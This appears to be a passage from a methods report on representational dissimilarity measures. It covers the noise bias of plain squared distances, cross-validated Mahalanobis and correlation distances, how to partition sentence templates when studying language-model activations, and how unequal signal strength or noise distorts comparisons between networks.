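For squared Euclidean distance, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let *T* be the total noise variance of a single input, summed over all units, and let each pattern be the average of *n* independent inputs. The estimated patterns are *x* + *e* and *y* + *f*, where *e* and *f* are independent errors with mean zero. Averaging reduces the expected squared length of each error to *T*/*n*. The squared distance between the estimates is

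‖*x* − *y*‖² + 2(*x* − *y*) · (*e* − *f*) + ‖*e* − *f*‖².

The middle term averages to zero because the errors average to zero. The last term averages to *T*/*n* + *T*/*n* because the errors are independent. The expected squared distance is therefore the true squared distance plus 2*T*/*n*.

If the true squared distance is 1, *T* = 4 and *n* = 16, the expected estimate is 1 + 8/16 = 1.5. For two conditions with identical true patterns, the expected estimate would be 0.5 instead of 0. Raising *n* to 160 reduces the bias to 0.05.

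Whitening doesn't remove this bias. It gives every direction a noise variance of 1, so *T* becomes the number of units. With 8,192 units and 100 inputs per condition, the bias is about 164 even if the noise covariance is known exactly, so a true squared distance of 20 would be estimated as about 184.

When all conditions have the same noise and the same number of inputs, the bias is the same for every pair. The expected squared distances keep their order, but their ratios shrink. With a bias of 0.5, for example, true values of 1 and 4 become 1.5 and 4.5, so the ratio falls from 4 to 3. Individual estimates still vary around these expected values, so some pairs can swap ranks. Unequal noise makes the bias differ between pairs, which can change even the expected order. Cross-validated distances, covered in the next section, remove the bias.

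### Anisotropy and the mean pattern

All the activation vectors in a layer can point in nearly the same direction. This tendency is called anisotropy. The usual measure is the mean cosine similarity between vectors, which is close to 1 in a strongly anisotropic layer. A Gemma language model discussed later in the report is one example.

Anisotropy can arise when every pattern contains the same large component *m*, to which each condition adds a smaller specific part. If the specific parts all have length *s* and are perpendicular to *m*, the cosine distance between two patterns equals the cosine distance between their specific parts multiplied by *s*²/(‖*m*‖² + *s*²). When *m* is ten times as long as the specific parts, this factor is 1/101, so distances can range only from 0 to about 0.02 instead of from 0 to 2.

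Dividing every distance by 101 doesn't affect a rank correlation, although very small distances are more vulnerable to rounding, as the untrained speech networks showed. A more serious problem arises when the specific parts differ in length. Suppose four conditions evoke these patterns:

- dog: (10, 1, 0)
- wolf: (10, 3, 0)
- car: (10, 0, 1)
- truck: (10, −4, −1)

The mean pattern over the four conditions is (10, 0, 0). Wolf has the same specific part as dog but three times as strong, and car has a different specific part. Subtracting the mean pattern from all four changes the distances as follows:

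| Distance | dog–wolf, before | dog–wolf, after | dog–car, before | dog–car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.021 | 0 | 0.016 | 1.5 |

Subtracting the same vector from both patterns in each pair leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged. By cosine and correlation distance, dog is closer to car than to wolf before the subtraction and closer to wolf afterward.

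Before the subtraction, the cosine distances are nearly proportional to the squared Euclidean ones. When the specific parts are perpendicular to a much longer shared component *m*, the cosine distance is approximately the squared Euclidean distance divided by 2‖*m*‖². In a strongly anisotropic layer, the strength of a pattern therefore affects cosine distance almost as much as it affects Euclidean distance, even though a researcher may have chosen cosine distance to remove that effect.

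Subtracting the mean pattern solves this problem but makes each cosine distance depend on the other conditions in the set. Leaving truck out of the example changes the mean pattern, which raises the centered cosine distance between dog and wolf from 0 to 1.55 and lowers the distance between dog and car to 0.68. Dog is then closer to car than to wolf again. With only two conditions, centering makes any two different patterns exact opposites, at a distance of 2. One way to avoid this dependence is to compute the mean from a large, separate sample of inputs and subtract that same mean in every condition set.

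Centering on the mean pattern subtracts each unit's average over conditions, whereas Pearson correlation subtracts each condition's average over units. "Mean-centering" can refer to either, so a report should specify which average was subtracted.

### Evidence on reliability

*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther et al., 2016) compared measures by how reproducible their RDMs were. The paper used simulations and four fMRI datasets to test Euclidean, Mahalanobis, and correlation distances, as well as the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell two conditions apart. A common test of reproducibility is to compute one RDM from each half of a person's data and correlate the two.

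The continuous distances were substantially more reliable than classification accuracy, which Walther and colleagues explained by two weaknesses of accuracy. It comes in discrete steps, so a classifier tested on eight patterns can only score 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on, and once it gets all eight right, moving the conditions farther apart can't raise its score. The classifier's boundary is also vulnerable to shifts that move all the patterns together between scanning runs. Noise whitening improved reliability for every measure. They preferred the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance to both classification accuracy and correlation distance, partly because its zero point is interpretable.

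Later evidence on whitening is mixed. In *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization on the reliability of neural dissimilarity*, Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021) tested it on three other fMRI datasets, of people viewing striped gratings, photographs of objects, or videos of people touching each other or handling objects. Its effect varied greatly across datasets, brain regions and measures. They also cite an earlier study in which whitening improved recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and another in which it made fMRI results less reliable unless combined with a second noise-reduction method. They recommend caution about adding such steps to an analysis.

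All of this evidence comes from brain recordings, where the noise includes head movement, scanner drift and correlations between neighboring voxels. In a language model, the scatter of sentences around a concept's mean pattern has other causes, so whitening may help more or less. Researchers can check by splitting their inputs in half, computing an RDM from each half, and testing whether the two RDMs agree more with whitening than without it. But a reliable measure doesn't necessarily capture the intended geometry, because a large component shared by all the patterns can distort cosine distances in both halves.

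### Euclidean or correlation distance

The main argument for Euclidean-type distances, including Mahalanobis, is that they don't depend on the baseline. Researchers don't have to decide what counts as zero activation, and adding or removing a condition doesn't change the distances between the others. These distances are also easier to interpret than correlation distance. A true distance of zero means the patterns are identical, not just that they have the same shape, as it would with correlation distance. After whitening, a larger distance means a linear decoder can separate the conditions more easily.

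Correlation distance can be misleading when patterns are weak. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, describe two conditions that barely activate a brain region. The measured patterns are mostly noise, so they are nearly uncorrelated and their correlation distance is close to 1, even though no decoder could tell the two conditions apart.

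Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a pattern, which is sometimes useful. If wolf evokes the same pattern as dog, but three times as strongly only because of how the test sentences were worded, a researcher may want to treat the two patterns as the same. Correlation distance is not needed to remove a uniform difference in scale between two whole networks, because correlating their RDMs already does that.

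fMRI provides another reason to use correlation distance, but it doesn't apply to networks. The averaging of neurons within each voxel cancels much of the detail in their activity but preserves changes in its overall level. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that subtracting each pattern's own mean corrects the resulting distortion under idealized conditions. They conclude that this subtraction accounts for the success of correlation distance in fMRI, and they recommend keeping it while dropping the scaling that causes trouble with weak patterns. When single neurons are sampled at random, they find the subtraction unnecessary and slightly harmful. Network activations are even more direct, because a researcher can record every unit in a layer. The subtraction can also discard information: Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte note that mean activity may itself encode a feature such as the intensity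 of a stimulus.

Squared Euclidean distance is therefore the better default for most comparisons between networks, with whitening if the goal is to measure how well conditions can be told apart. Correlation distances, computed after subtracting a fixed mean pattern, take little extra work to add. If two networks agree on Euclidean distances but much less on correlation distances, part of their agreement may come from how strongly each condition activates them, although noise in the weaker patterns can produce the same drop.

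## Cross-validated distances

Cross-validation removes the bias that noise adds to the plain squared distance. It estimates the pattern difference twice, from separate inputs, and multiplies the two estimates together instead of multiplying one estimate by itself. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so their products average to zero.

### The algorithm

With two partitions, the calculation for conditions *x* and *y* has five steps:

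1. Divide the inputs for each condition into partitions A and B, with no input in both.
2. Average the activations within each partition. Condition *x* then has two patterns, *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ, and so does every other condition.
3. Estimate the noise covariance and whiten all the patterns with the same matrix. Compute the residuals from each condition's mean within its own partition, because residuals from the overall mean can make the two partitions slightly dependent.
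4. Subtract to get two estimates of the difference, *x*ᴬ − *y*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ − *y*ᴮ.
5. Take the inner product of these two differences.

The result is the crossnobis distance, short for cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. Skipping step 3 gives the cross-validated squared Euclidean distance. Some researchers also divide by the number of units to compare layers or brain regions of different sizes.

The name comes from testing classifiers on data they weren't trained on. After whitening, the difference between the two conditions in A gives the direction along which a linear classifier would separate them. The inner product then measures how far apart the conditions are along that direction in B.

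With more than two partitions, the cross-validated distance is the average of the inner products over all pairs of different partitions. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) shows that this differs from the plain distance only in which products it averages. With *M* partitions of equal size, the plain distance averages *M*² products, because it multiplies each partition's difference by that of every partition, including itself. The cross-validated distance leaves out the *M* products of a partition with itself. With five partitions, it averages 20 of the 25 products.

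### Why the noise drops out

Let *δ* = *x* − *y* be the true difference after whitening. Partition A gives the estimate *δ* + *a* and partition B gives *δ* + *b*, where the errors *a* and *b* have mean zero and are independent of each other. Multiplying out the inner product gives

(*δ* + *a*) · (*δ* + *b*) = ‖*δ*‖² + *δ* · *b* + *a* · *δ* + *a* · *b*.

The second and third terms average to zero because each multiplies a fixed vector by an error with mean zero. The last term also averages to zero, because the expected product of independent errors is the product of their means. Only the true squared distance ‖*δ*‖² remains. The plain distance has *a* · *a* in place of *a* · *b*, and *a* · *a* averages to more than zero whenever there is noise.

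The proof doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian or equally strong in every condition, so one condition can have fewer inputs than another. It also doesn't require the errors of *x* and *y* to be independent within a partition, but the errors in A must be independent of the errors in B.

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues simulated data that contained only noise. They listed four conditions in order, gave neighboring conditions slightly correlated errors (0.15), and compared the resulting distances with two models. The first model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the second grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither model was correct, but plain distances favored the first model in 76.8% of the simulations, because the correlated errors reduced the distances between neighbors. With cross-validated distances, each model was favored in half of the simulations.

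### A worked case

Suppose a layer has two units and the true difference is (1, 0), so the true squared distance is 1. Partition A gives the difference (1.2, −0.4) and partition B gives (0.8, 0.6). The cross-validated distance is 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72. Averaging the two differences gives (1, 0.1), whose squared length is 1.01, so the plain distance happens to be closer to the true value in this example.

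The advantage of cross-validation appears only over repeated samples. The error in A was (0.2, −0.4) and the error in B was (−0.2, 0.6). If each error was equally likely to have had the opposite sign, there were four possible outcomes:

| Difference in A | Difference in B | Cross-validated distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −0.4) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| (1.2, −0.4) | (1.2, −0.6) | 1.68 | 1.69 |
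| (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | (1.2, −0.6) | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| **Average** | | **1.00** | **1.15** |

The cross-validated distance averages exactly 1, although no single outcome equals 1.

### Negative values and the meaning of zero

If two conditions have identical true patterns, the estimate is just *a* · *b*, which is negative about half the time. A negative value means that the differences measured in A and B point more than 90° apart. A true squared distance can't be negative, but the estimates must sometimes be negative to average zero.

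Replacing negative estimates with zero would therefore bring back the bias. If the estimates for two identical conditions follow a normal distribution around zero, replacing the negative ones raises the average from zero to 0.4 standard deviations. Some later steps, such as taking a square root or drawing a map of the conditions, need valid distances, but the comparison of RDMs can use negative values as they are.

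Because a distance of zero now means that the true patterns are the same, researchers can test whether a distance exceeds zero or whether one distance is twice another. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, ran such tests on fMRI data from the left motor cortex of a person who tapped one finger at a time. This side of the brain mainly controls the right hand. All ten pairs of right-hand fingers evoked significantly different patterns, as did six of the ten pairs of left-hand fingers. Plain distances would have been positive for all twenty pairs whether or not the true patterns differed.

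Cross-validation can also change how a measured distance varies over time. *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG* (Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy, 2018) compared distance measures on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from 16 people who viewed pictures of 92 objects. MEG records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. From about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, classifiers became steadily worse at identifying it from the recordings. The cross-validated distance declined along with classifier accuracy, but the plain Euclidean distance stayed high.

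### The cost in variance

Leaving out some of the products makes the estimate more variable. For Gaussian noise that is uncorrelated between units, the results of Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam give the variance of the cross-validated squared distance as

4‖*δ*‖²*v*/*M* + 2*Pv*²/(*M*(*M* − 1)),

where *P* is the number of units and *v* is the noise variance of each unit in one partition's estimated difference. The first term grows with the true distance, so longer distances have larger errors. The second comes from multiplying noise by noise and is present even when the true distance is zero. (Two distances that share a condition also have correlated errors, which matters for comparing RDMs.)

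The plain distance has the same first term, but its second term is smaller by a factor of (*M* − 1)/*M*. Two partitions therefore double the noise-by-noise part of the variance, whereas ten increase it by only a ninth. Consider again a layer of 8,192 units with 100 inputs per condition, a known noise covariance and a true squared distance of 20:

| Estimator | Expected value | Standard deviation |
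|---|---|---|
| Plain | 184 | 2.9 |
| Cross-validated, 2 partitions | 20 | 3.8 |
| Cross-validated, 10 partitions | 20 | 3.0 |
| Cross-validated, 100 partitions | 20 | 2.9 |

With 100 partitions, each partition holds a single input, and removing the bias adds almost no spread to the estimates. In real data the spread would probably be larger, because whitening with shrinkage leaves some correlation between units. In simulations based on fMRI, Diedrichsen and colleagues found that ignoring these correlations made their predicted variance too small.

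The cross-validated distance estimates were also close to normally distributed. With only 30 voxels, large positive errors were somewhat more common than under a normal distribution, which could produce extra false positives. With 375 voxels, a test at the 5% level gave false positives 4.97% of the time. Network layers usually have more than 375 units, but strong correlations between units could make a wide layer behave like a much narrower one.

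In the MEG data, cross-validation added little variance to Euclidean distances. Guggenmos and colleagues correlated RDMs from two recording sessions, and cross-validation lowered this correlation by 0.005, which was not statistically significant. The plain distance remains a reasonable choice if only the order of the distances matters and every condition has the same number of inputs and equal, independent noise.

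### Between-condition minus within-condition distances

Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, rewrite the two-partition formula. Writing *d*² for an ordinary squared Euclidean distance, they show that the cross-validated distance equals

½[*d*²(*x*ᴬ, *y*ᴮ) + *d*²(*x*ᴮ, *y*ᴬ)] − ½[*d*²(*x*ᴬ, *x*ᴮ) + *d*²(*y*ᴬ, *y*ᴮ)].

The first bracket contains distances between different conditions, which reflect both signal and noise. The second contains distances between each condition and itself, which reflect only noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal.

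The first bracket leaves out *d*²(*x*ᴬ, *y*ᴬ) and *d*²(*x*ᴮ, *y*ᴮ), the distances between conditions within the same partition. Caplette and Lippé argue that these two distances are just as informative as the others if inputs go into partitions at random and the errors of different conditions are unrelated. Their generalized cross-validated distance averages all four between-condition distances before subtracting the within-condition average.

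The ordinary version exceeds the generalized one by ½(*x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ) · (*y*ᴬ − *y*ᴮ). Both factors contain only noise. When the errors of *x* and *y* are unrelated, the product averages to zero and only adds variance, so removing it improves the estimate. With two partitions, this would lower the standard deviation in the 8,192-unit example from 3.8 to 3.4. With ten partitions, the ordinary version already has a standard deviation below 3.4, so the generalization is mainly useful when there are few partitions.

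Caplette and Lippé tested both versions on the MEG data that Guggenmos and colleagues had used. The generalized distance agreed slightly better between sessions and came closer to the truth in simulations with 92 conditions and 306 sensors. But those simulations gave every trial independent noise, so they did not test what happens when conditions share errors.

An older method, within-class correction, similarly takes the average distance between individual inputs from different conditions and subtracts the average distance between inputs from the same condition. With only two inputs per condition, this is identical to the generalized distance. With more inputs, and for squared Euclidean distance, it equals the plain distance between the two conditions' overall means minus an estimate of the noise bias for each condition. In Caplette and Lippé's simulations, it was slightly more accurate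 than the generalized distance at intermediate noise levels.

Subtracting the average within-condition distance from the between-condition distance removes the effect of variance exactly only if the distances are squared. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* (Nili, Walther and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two conditions with the same mean pattern, one with variance 0 and the other with variance 1. The typical unsquared distance is 1 between the conditions, 0 within the first and √2 within the second, so the difference is 1 − (0 + √2)/2 ≈ 0.29 even though the means are identical. With squared distances, it is 1 − (0 + 2)/2 = 0. Linear classifiers are also sensitive to such a difference in variance, so above-chance accuracy does not always mean that the mean patterns differ.

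### Cross-validating the correlation distance

Correlation distance is harder to correct because it divides by the strength of each pattern, and noise affects that strength too. Guggenmos and colleagues replaced every variance and covariance in the formula with a covariance between partitions:

1 − ½[cov(*x*ᴬ, *y*ᴮ) + cov(*x*ᴮ, *y*ᴬ)] / √(cov(*x*ᴬ, *x*ᴮ) cov(*y*ᴬ, *y*ᴮ)).

On average, the covariance between *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ equals the variance of the true pattern, without the noise. But when the pattern is weak, a single estimate can easily be near zero or negative. Suppose the numerator is 0.2 and the covariance for *y* is 1. If the covariance for *x* is 0.25, the distance is 0.6. If it is 0.01, the distance is −1, and if it is −0.01, the formula requires the square root of a negative number.

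To prevent this, Guggenmos and colleagues set a minimum for the covariances and another for the whole denominator, then limited the result to between 0 and 2. They chose both minimums by trying values on the data. Even with these limits, cross-validation lowered the correlation between sessions by 0.059 for this distance.

Guggenmos and colleagues also found that correlation distances fell when a picture appeared, as if the pictures had become harder to tell apart. This happened because all the pictures evoked a large shared response, which made their patterns more alike overall. Within-class correction removed the effect of this shared response, and they recommended it for correlation distance when such responses are a problem.

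Caplette and Lippé avoid the unstable denominator by standardizing each pattern first. They subtract the pattern's mean over units, divide by its standard deviation, and apply the cross-validated Euclidean formula to the results. After division by twice the number of units, this gives

½[*r*(*x*ᴬ, *x*ᴮ) + *r*(*y*ᴬ, *y*ᴮ)] − ½[*r*(*x*ᴬ, *y*ᴮ) + *r*(*x*ᴮ, *y*ᴬ)],

where *r* is the Pearson correlation. The generalized version again averages over all four between-condition correlations. No small covariance appears in a denominator, so the result always lies between −2 and 2.

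In the simulations, this new distance was more accurate than the version by Guggenmos and colleagues. In the MEG data, the older version's estimates at first agreed slightly better between sessions. Caplette and Lippé traced most of that advantage to the upper limit of 2, because estimates that reached the limit in both sessions matched perfectly. Without the limits on the final distance, the older version's reliability dropped sharply, and the new distance was more reliable most of the time. The new distance also started near zero and rose after a picture appeared.

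Caplette and Lippé acknowledge that neither method completely removes the bias in correlation distance. Suppose two true patterns correlate at 0.2, so their correlation distance is 0.8, and half the variance in each partition's estimate of a pattern is noise. The correlation is then about 0.5 between two estimates of the same pattern and about 0.1 between estimates of different patterns. The new distance is about 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, half the true value.

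Within-class correction does worse here because it correlates individual inputs. If each partition's pattern were an average of 20 inputs, the corrected distance would be about 0.04. Averaging first reduces the noise that would otherwise shrink the correlation, which probably explains why the new distance was much more accurate in simulations except at high noise levels. On the MEG data, however, within-class correction was the more reliable of the two, so agreement between sessions is not enough to show that a distance is correct.

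Noise affects correlation distances more for conditions with weaker patterns, so unequal signal strength can distort the geometry. The order of the distances would stay the same if noise scaled them all by the same factor.

### Choosing partitions for a network

Few studies appear to apply cross-validated distances to a network's own activations. The tests described above used brain recordings or simulations of them, and Caplette and Lippé note that their gains in reliability have not been tested on other kinds of data. One likely reason is that researchers often treat each image or sentence as its own condition, which leaves no noise to remove. When a condition instead stands for a concept, the proof applies to networks as well as brains, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

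The partitions need different inputs, since running the same sentences twice would only reproduce the plain distance. What differs between the partitions determines what the procedure treats as noise, and therefore how far the result generalizes:

| What differs between partitions | What averages out | What the result generalizes to |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | The other words around the concept | New sentences from the same source |
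| Templates | The wording of the template | New templates of the same kind |
| Images | The particular object, background and viewpoint | New images from the same collection |
| Training seeds | Accidents of a single training run | New networks trained in the same way |

Cross-validation can't separate a concept from anything else its sentences have in common across partitions. If every sentence about dogs comes from a pet-care website and every sentence about wolves from an encyclopedia, the distance between dog and wolf will include the difference between the two sources, however many sentences there are.

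Related inputs should also stay in the same partition. Two sentences from one article, or two crops of one photograph, probably have similar errors. If one goes into A and the other into B, the errors no longer cancel and the distances tend to be too large. A researcher can check for this by computing the distances twice, first with the sentences divided at random and then with whole articles kept together. If the distances are noticeably smaller the second time, the random division probably put shared errors in both partitions.

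Training seeds, the random starting points of training runs, need different treatment because units in separately trained networks don't correspond. Suppose two networks have the same geometry but their units are in a different order, so that the difference between dog and cat is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. The dot product of these differences is 0, although the squared distance in each network is 1. It is simpler to partition the inputs within each network, compute an RDM for each seed, and average the RDMs or examine how they vary. One can also rotate one network's patterns to fit the other's before multiplying, preferably fitting the rotation on a separate set of conditions.

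### When conditions share templates

The generalized distance can be wrong when researchers put every concept into the same templates, as they often do. Suppose partition A uses "This is a dog" and "This is a cat", while partition B uses "I saw a dog" and "I saw a cat". The true patterns are (1, 0) for dog and (0, 0) for cat, so the true squared distance is 1. Partition A's template adds (0, 1) to both patterns, and partition B's adds (0, −1).

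In partition A, dog is at (1, 1) and cat at (0, 1), and in partition B they are at (1, −1) and (0, −1). Subtracting cat from dog cancels the effect of the template and gives (1, 0) in both partitions. The ordinary cross-validated distance is therefore 1, which is correct.

The generalized distance uses four between-condition distances. The two within a partition are 1 and the two across partitions are 5, so their average is 3. The two dog patterns are 4 apart, and so are the two cat patterns. The generalized distance is therefore 3 − 4 = −1.

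The generalized version leaves out the product ½(*x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ) · (*y*ᴬ − *y*ᴮ), which determines the size of its error. With shared templates, both factors contain the same difference between template effects, so the product no longer averages to zero. If the researcher draws templates independently for A and B, the product averages *τ*², the expected squared length of the shared error in one partition. The generalized distance then underestimates the true distance by *τ*² on average, while the ordinary version remains unbiased.

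If all conditions share all their templates, every distance is reduced by the same amount, so the expected order of the distances doesn't change, but a distance of zero no longer means that two conditions are the same. If only some conditions share templates, those conditions appear closer together than they are. Within-class correction has the same problem, because it also subtracts variation between templates as noise, although that variation has already canceled.

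Caplette and Lippé warn that their generalization doesn't apply when partitions are fixed rather than random. They expect this to affect few studies, since experiments usually present conditions in random order, and they recommend abandoning the ordinary version. That advice doesn't suit network studies with shared templates. Brain imaging can have a similar problem. Recordings made close together in time tend to resemble each other, so Nili and colleagues leave out distances within a partition.

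Assigning sentences to partitions at random, separately for each concept, doesn't solve the problem, because the same template can then affect both partitions with opposite signs, so their errors are no longer independent. Suppose partition A contains "This is a dog" and "I saw a cat", and partition B contains the other two sentences. The differences are then (1, 2) and (1, −2), and even the ordinary cross-validated distance is 1 − 4 = −3. The analysis should put all sentences built from a given template in the same partition and use the ordinary cross-validated distance.

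## How unequal signal strength across conditions distorts the comparison

Conditions differ in how strongly they activate a network and in how precisely researchers can estimate their patterns. Either difference can change an RDM even when the relations among the conditions stay the same. Unequal noise lengthens some distances more than others. When strength is unequal, some true patterns are longer than others, which puts the strong conditions far from everything else. Attenuation affects only cosine and correlation distances, and makes similar patterns look less similar, especially when one of them is weak. Cross-validating a squared distance corrects for unequal noise but not for unequal strength.

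### Unequal noise

Each condition adds *T*/*n* to an expected plain squared distance, where *T* is the total noise variance of one input and *n* is the number of inputs. Suppose *T* = 4 and the true squared distance is 1 for three pairs of conditions:

| Inputs behind the two conditions | Noise added | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 16 and 4 | 0.25 + 1 | 2.25 |
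| 4 and 4 | 1 + 1 | 3 |

The true distance is the same for all three pairs, but the plain distance is twice as large for the last pair as for the first. Rank correlation doesn't correct this, because the noise has put equal distances in an order. Cross-validated distances average 1 for all three pairs, although the estimates vary more for the pair with few inputs.

Diedrichsen and colleagues note that in brain research, conditions often end up with unequal numbers of trials when researchers discard those on which a participant made a mistake. Sentences collected from a corpus can be similarly unequal, with thousands for "dog" but only a dozen for "wolverine".

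Noise can differ between conditions even when the counts are equal, because *T* can differ too. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) measured how widely the activations for 39,621 words scatter in BERT, a language model. They recorded each word's activations in ten Wikipedia sentences and found the radius of the smallest sphere containing all ten patterns. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training data. Part of this spread comes from words with several meanings, but frequency still predicted the radius after they accounted for the number of senses. If one word's patterns scatter 1.5 times as widely as another's, its *T* is 2.25 times as large, so it needs 2.25 times as many sentences to have the same bias.

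### Noise that follows the design of the experiment

Errors can also be correlated between conditions, and the correlations can follow the design of the experiment closely enough to look like a finding. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed this with fMRI data from a task with 16 conditions. Participants saw a face and a house superimposed and judged one of the two. Under the task's rules, some conditions often followed certain others, which divided the 16 into three groups. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, the activity patterns appeared to cluster into the same three groups, as if the region represented the structure of the task.

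Cai and colleagues then replaced the recordings with random numbers and ran the same analysis. The similarities between conditions in this noise explained 84% of the variance in the similarities from the real data.

The blood-flow response to an event typically lasts more than 12 seconds, so the responses to events that come close together overlap. Researchers use regression to separate them, but this leaves correlated errors in the estimated patterns. If *b*ᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors for conditions *i* and *j*, noise adds *b*ᵢᵢ + *b*ⱼⱼ − 2*b*ᵢⱼ to the expected squared distance for each voxel. Unequal numbers of inputs change the first two terms. The order of events in the task also changes the last term, so the distances between conditions that often follow each other can be too short or too long.

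Spurious structure appeared even without the regression. Cai and colleagues assigned the event times of the 16-condition task to recordings of people at rest and compared the raw activity at those times. The structure arose because fMRI noise at one moment resembles the noise a few seconds later. The structure they had predicted from timing and noise alone explained 51% of the variance in these similarities.

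To test possible solutions, Cai and colleagues added a known geometry to resting-state recordings. When the signal was weakest, similarities computed within scanning runs correlated at −0.06 with the true ones, about what pure noise would give. Comparing patterns from separate runs worked better, and with noise whitening it was the best method when the signal was strong. When the signal was weak, their own Bayesian RSA worked best, though it still had some bias at very low signal levels. It estimates the similarity structure directly from the recordings without estimating the patterns first. They urge caution where signals are weak or the order of conditions can't be fully randomized, but they don't conclude that earlier RSA results are generally wrong. They recommend a different random order for each run and participant.

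Neural networks have no blood flow, and inputs run separately don't affect each other, but a similar problem could arise when many concepts share one long prompt. If "wolf" always comes right after "dog" in a decoder-only model's prompt, the activation patterns for the two words share most of their context. Cross-validation would not remove this effect if both partitions used the same order. The simplest solution is to give each concept its own input.

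### Unequal strength

Suppose four conditions evoke mutually perpendicular patterns, three of length 1 and one of length 3. The squared distance between two perpendicular patterns is the sum of their squared lengths, so it is 1 + 1 = 2 between two weak conditions and 1 + 9 = 10 between a weak condition and the strong one. All six pairs are equally unrelated in direction, but the RDM shows a cluster of three conditions and one outlier. Cross-validation would not remove this distortion, because the example contains no noise.

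Another network with perpendicular patterns of the same lengths would have an identical RDM, so the correlation between the two RDMs would be 1. If the strong condition were instead the first of the four in one network and the last in the other, only two of the six distances would match (the long one between conditions 1 and 4 and the short one between conditions 2 and 3), and the correlation would be −0.33.

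These two numbers follow from a general rule. When the patterns within each network are mutually perpendicular and there are at least three conditions, the Pearson correlation between the two networks' squared distances equals the correlation between their squared pattern lengths. For example, if the squared lengths of 50 such patterns correlate at 0.6 across the networks, the RDMs of squared distances also correlate at 0.6. In a layer with thousands of units, unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so the rule should hold approximately for largely unrelated concepts.

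Unequal signal strength can also make it harder to see that two networks differ in which conditions are similar. Suppose condition 4 has the stronger signal in both networks. In network A, the cosine is 0.4 for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 and zero for the rest. In network B, it is 0.4 for pairs 1–3 and 2–4 instead.

| Pair | Cosine distance, A | Cosine distance, B | Squared Euclidean, A | Squared Euclidean, B |
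|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2–4 | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 3–4 | 0.6 | 1 | 7.6 | 10 |

The networks pair the conditions differently, and their cosine distances correlate at −0.50, but their squared Euclidean distances correlate at 0.93. Ranking the Euclidean distances lowers the correlation only to 0.73.

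Real image networks show a related effect. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare layers of large networks trained on small sets of pictures, treating each picture as its own condition. CKA was very high across long stretches of consecutive layers within one network, but low between the same layers of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

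A few pictures caused both results. Their activation vectors were much longer than those of a typical picture and pointed in similar directions. These dominant pictures had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly, while plain white ones had much less effect. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the 10% most dominant pictures, the block of similar layers disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough.

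*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that removing a layer's first principal component, the direction along which its activations vary most, nearly eliminated the block. Length was probably not the only cause, since the dominant pictures also shared a direction. A cosine-based version of CKA weakened the blocks but did not remove them. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites Davari and colleagues, who raised and lowered CKA by moving a subset of the points without changing the network's behavior.

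### Attenuation

Scaling every pattern to the same length removes differences in strength, but it introduces another error when the patterns are noisy. A cosine is the inner product of two patterns divided by both their lengths. Independent noise leaves the expected inner product unchanged but lengthens both estimated patterns, so the cosine moves toward zero.

The size of this effect depends on each pattern's reliability, which is the signal's share of its expected squared length:

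*ρ* = ‖*x*‖² / (‖*x*‖² + *T*/*n*).

When the noise is spread over many units, the observed cosine is approximately the true cosine multiplied by √(*ρ*ₓ*ρ*ᵧ), where *ρ*ₓ and *ρ*ᵧ are the reliabilities of the two patterns. If the true cosine is 0.8, the true distance is 0.2, but the observed distance can be much longer:

| Reliabilities | Observed cosine | Observed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
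| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The ranking of pairs by distance can also change. Two reliable conditions with a true cosine of 0.5 have an observed distance of 0.55, so they appear closer than the pair in the second row, although their true distance is much larger.

Perpendicular patterns stay at a distance of 1 no matter how reliable they are, and patterns that point in opposite directions appear less opposed than they are. The distances between a weak-signal condition and the others therefore all move toward 1, and that condition looks about equally unrelated to all of them.

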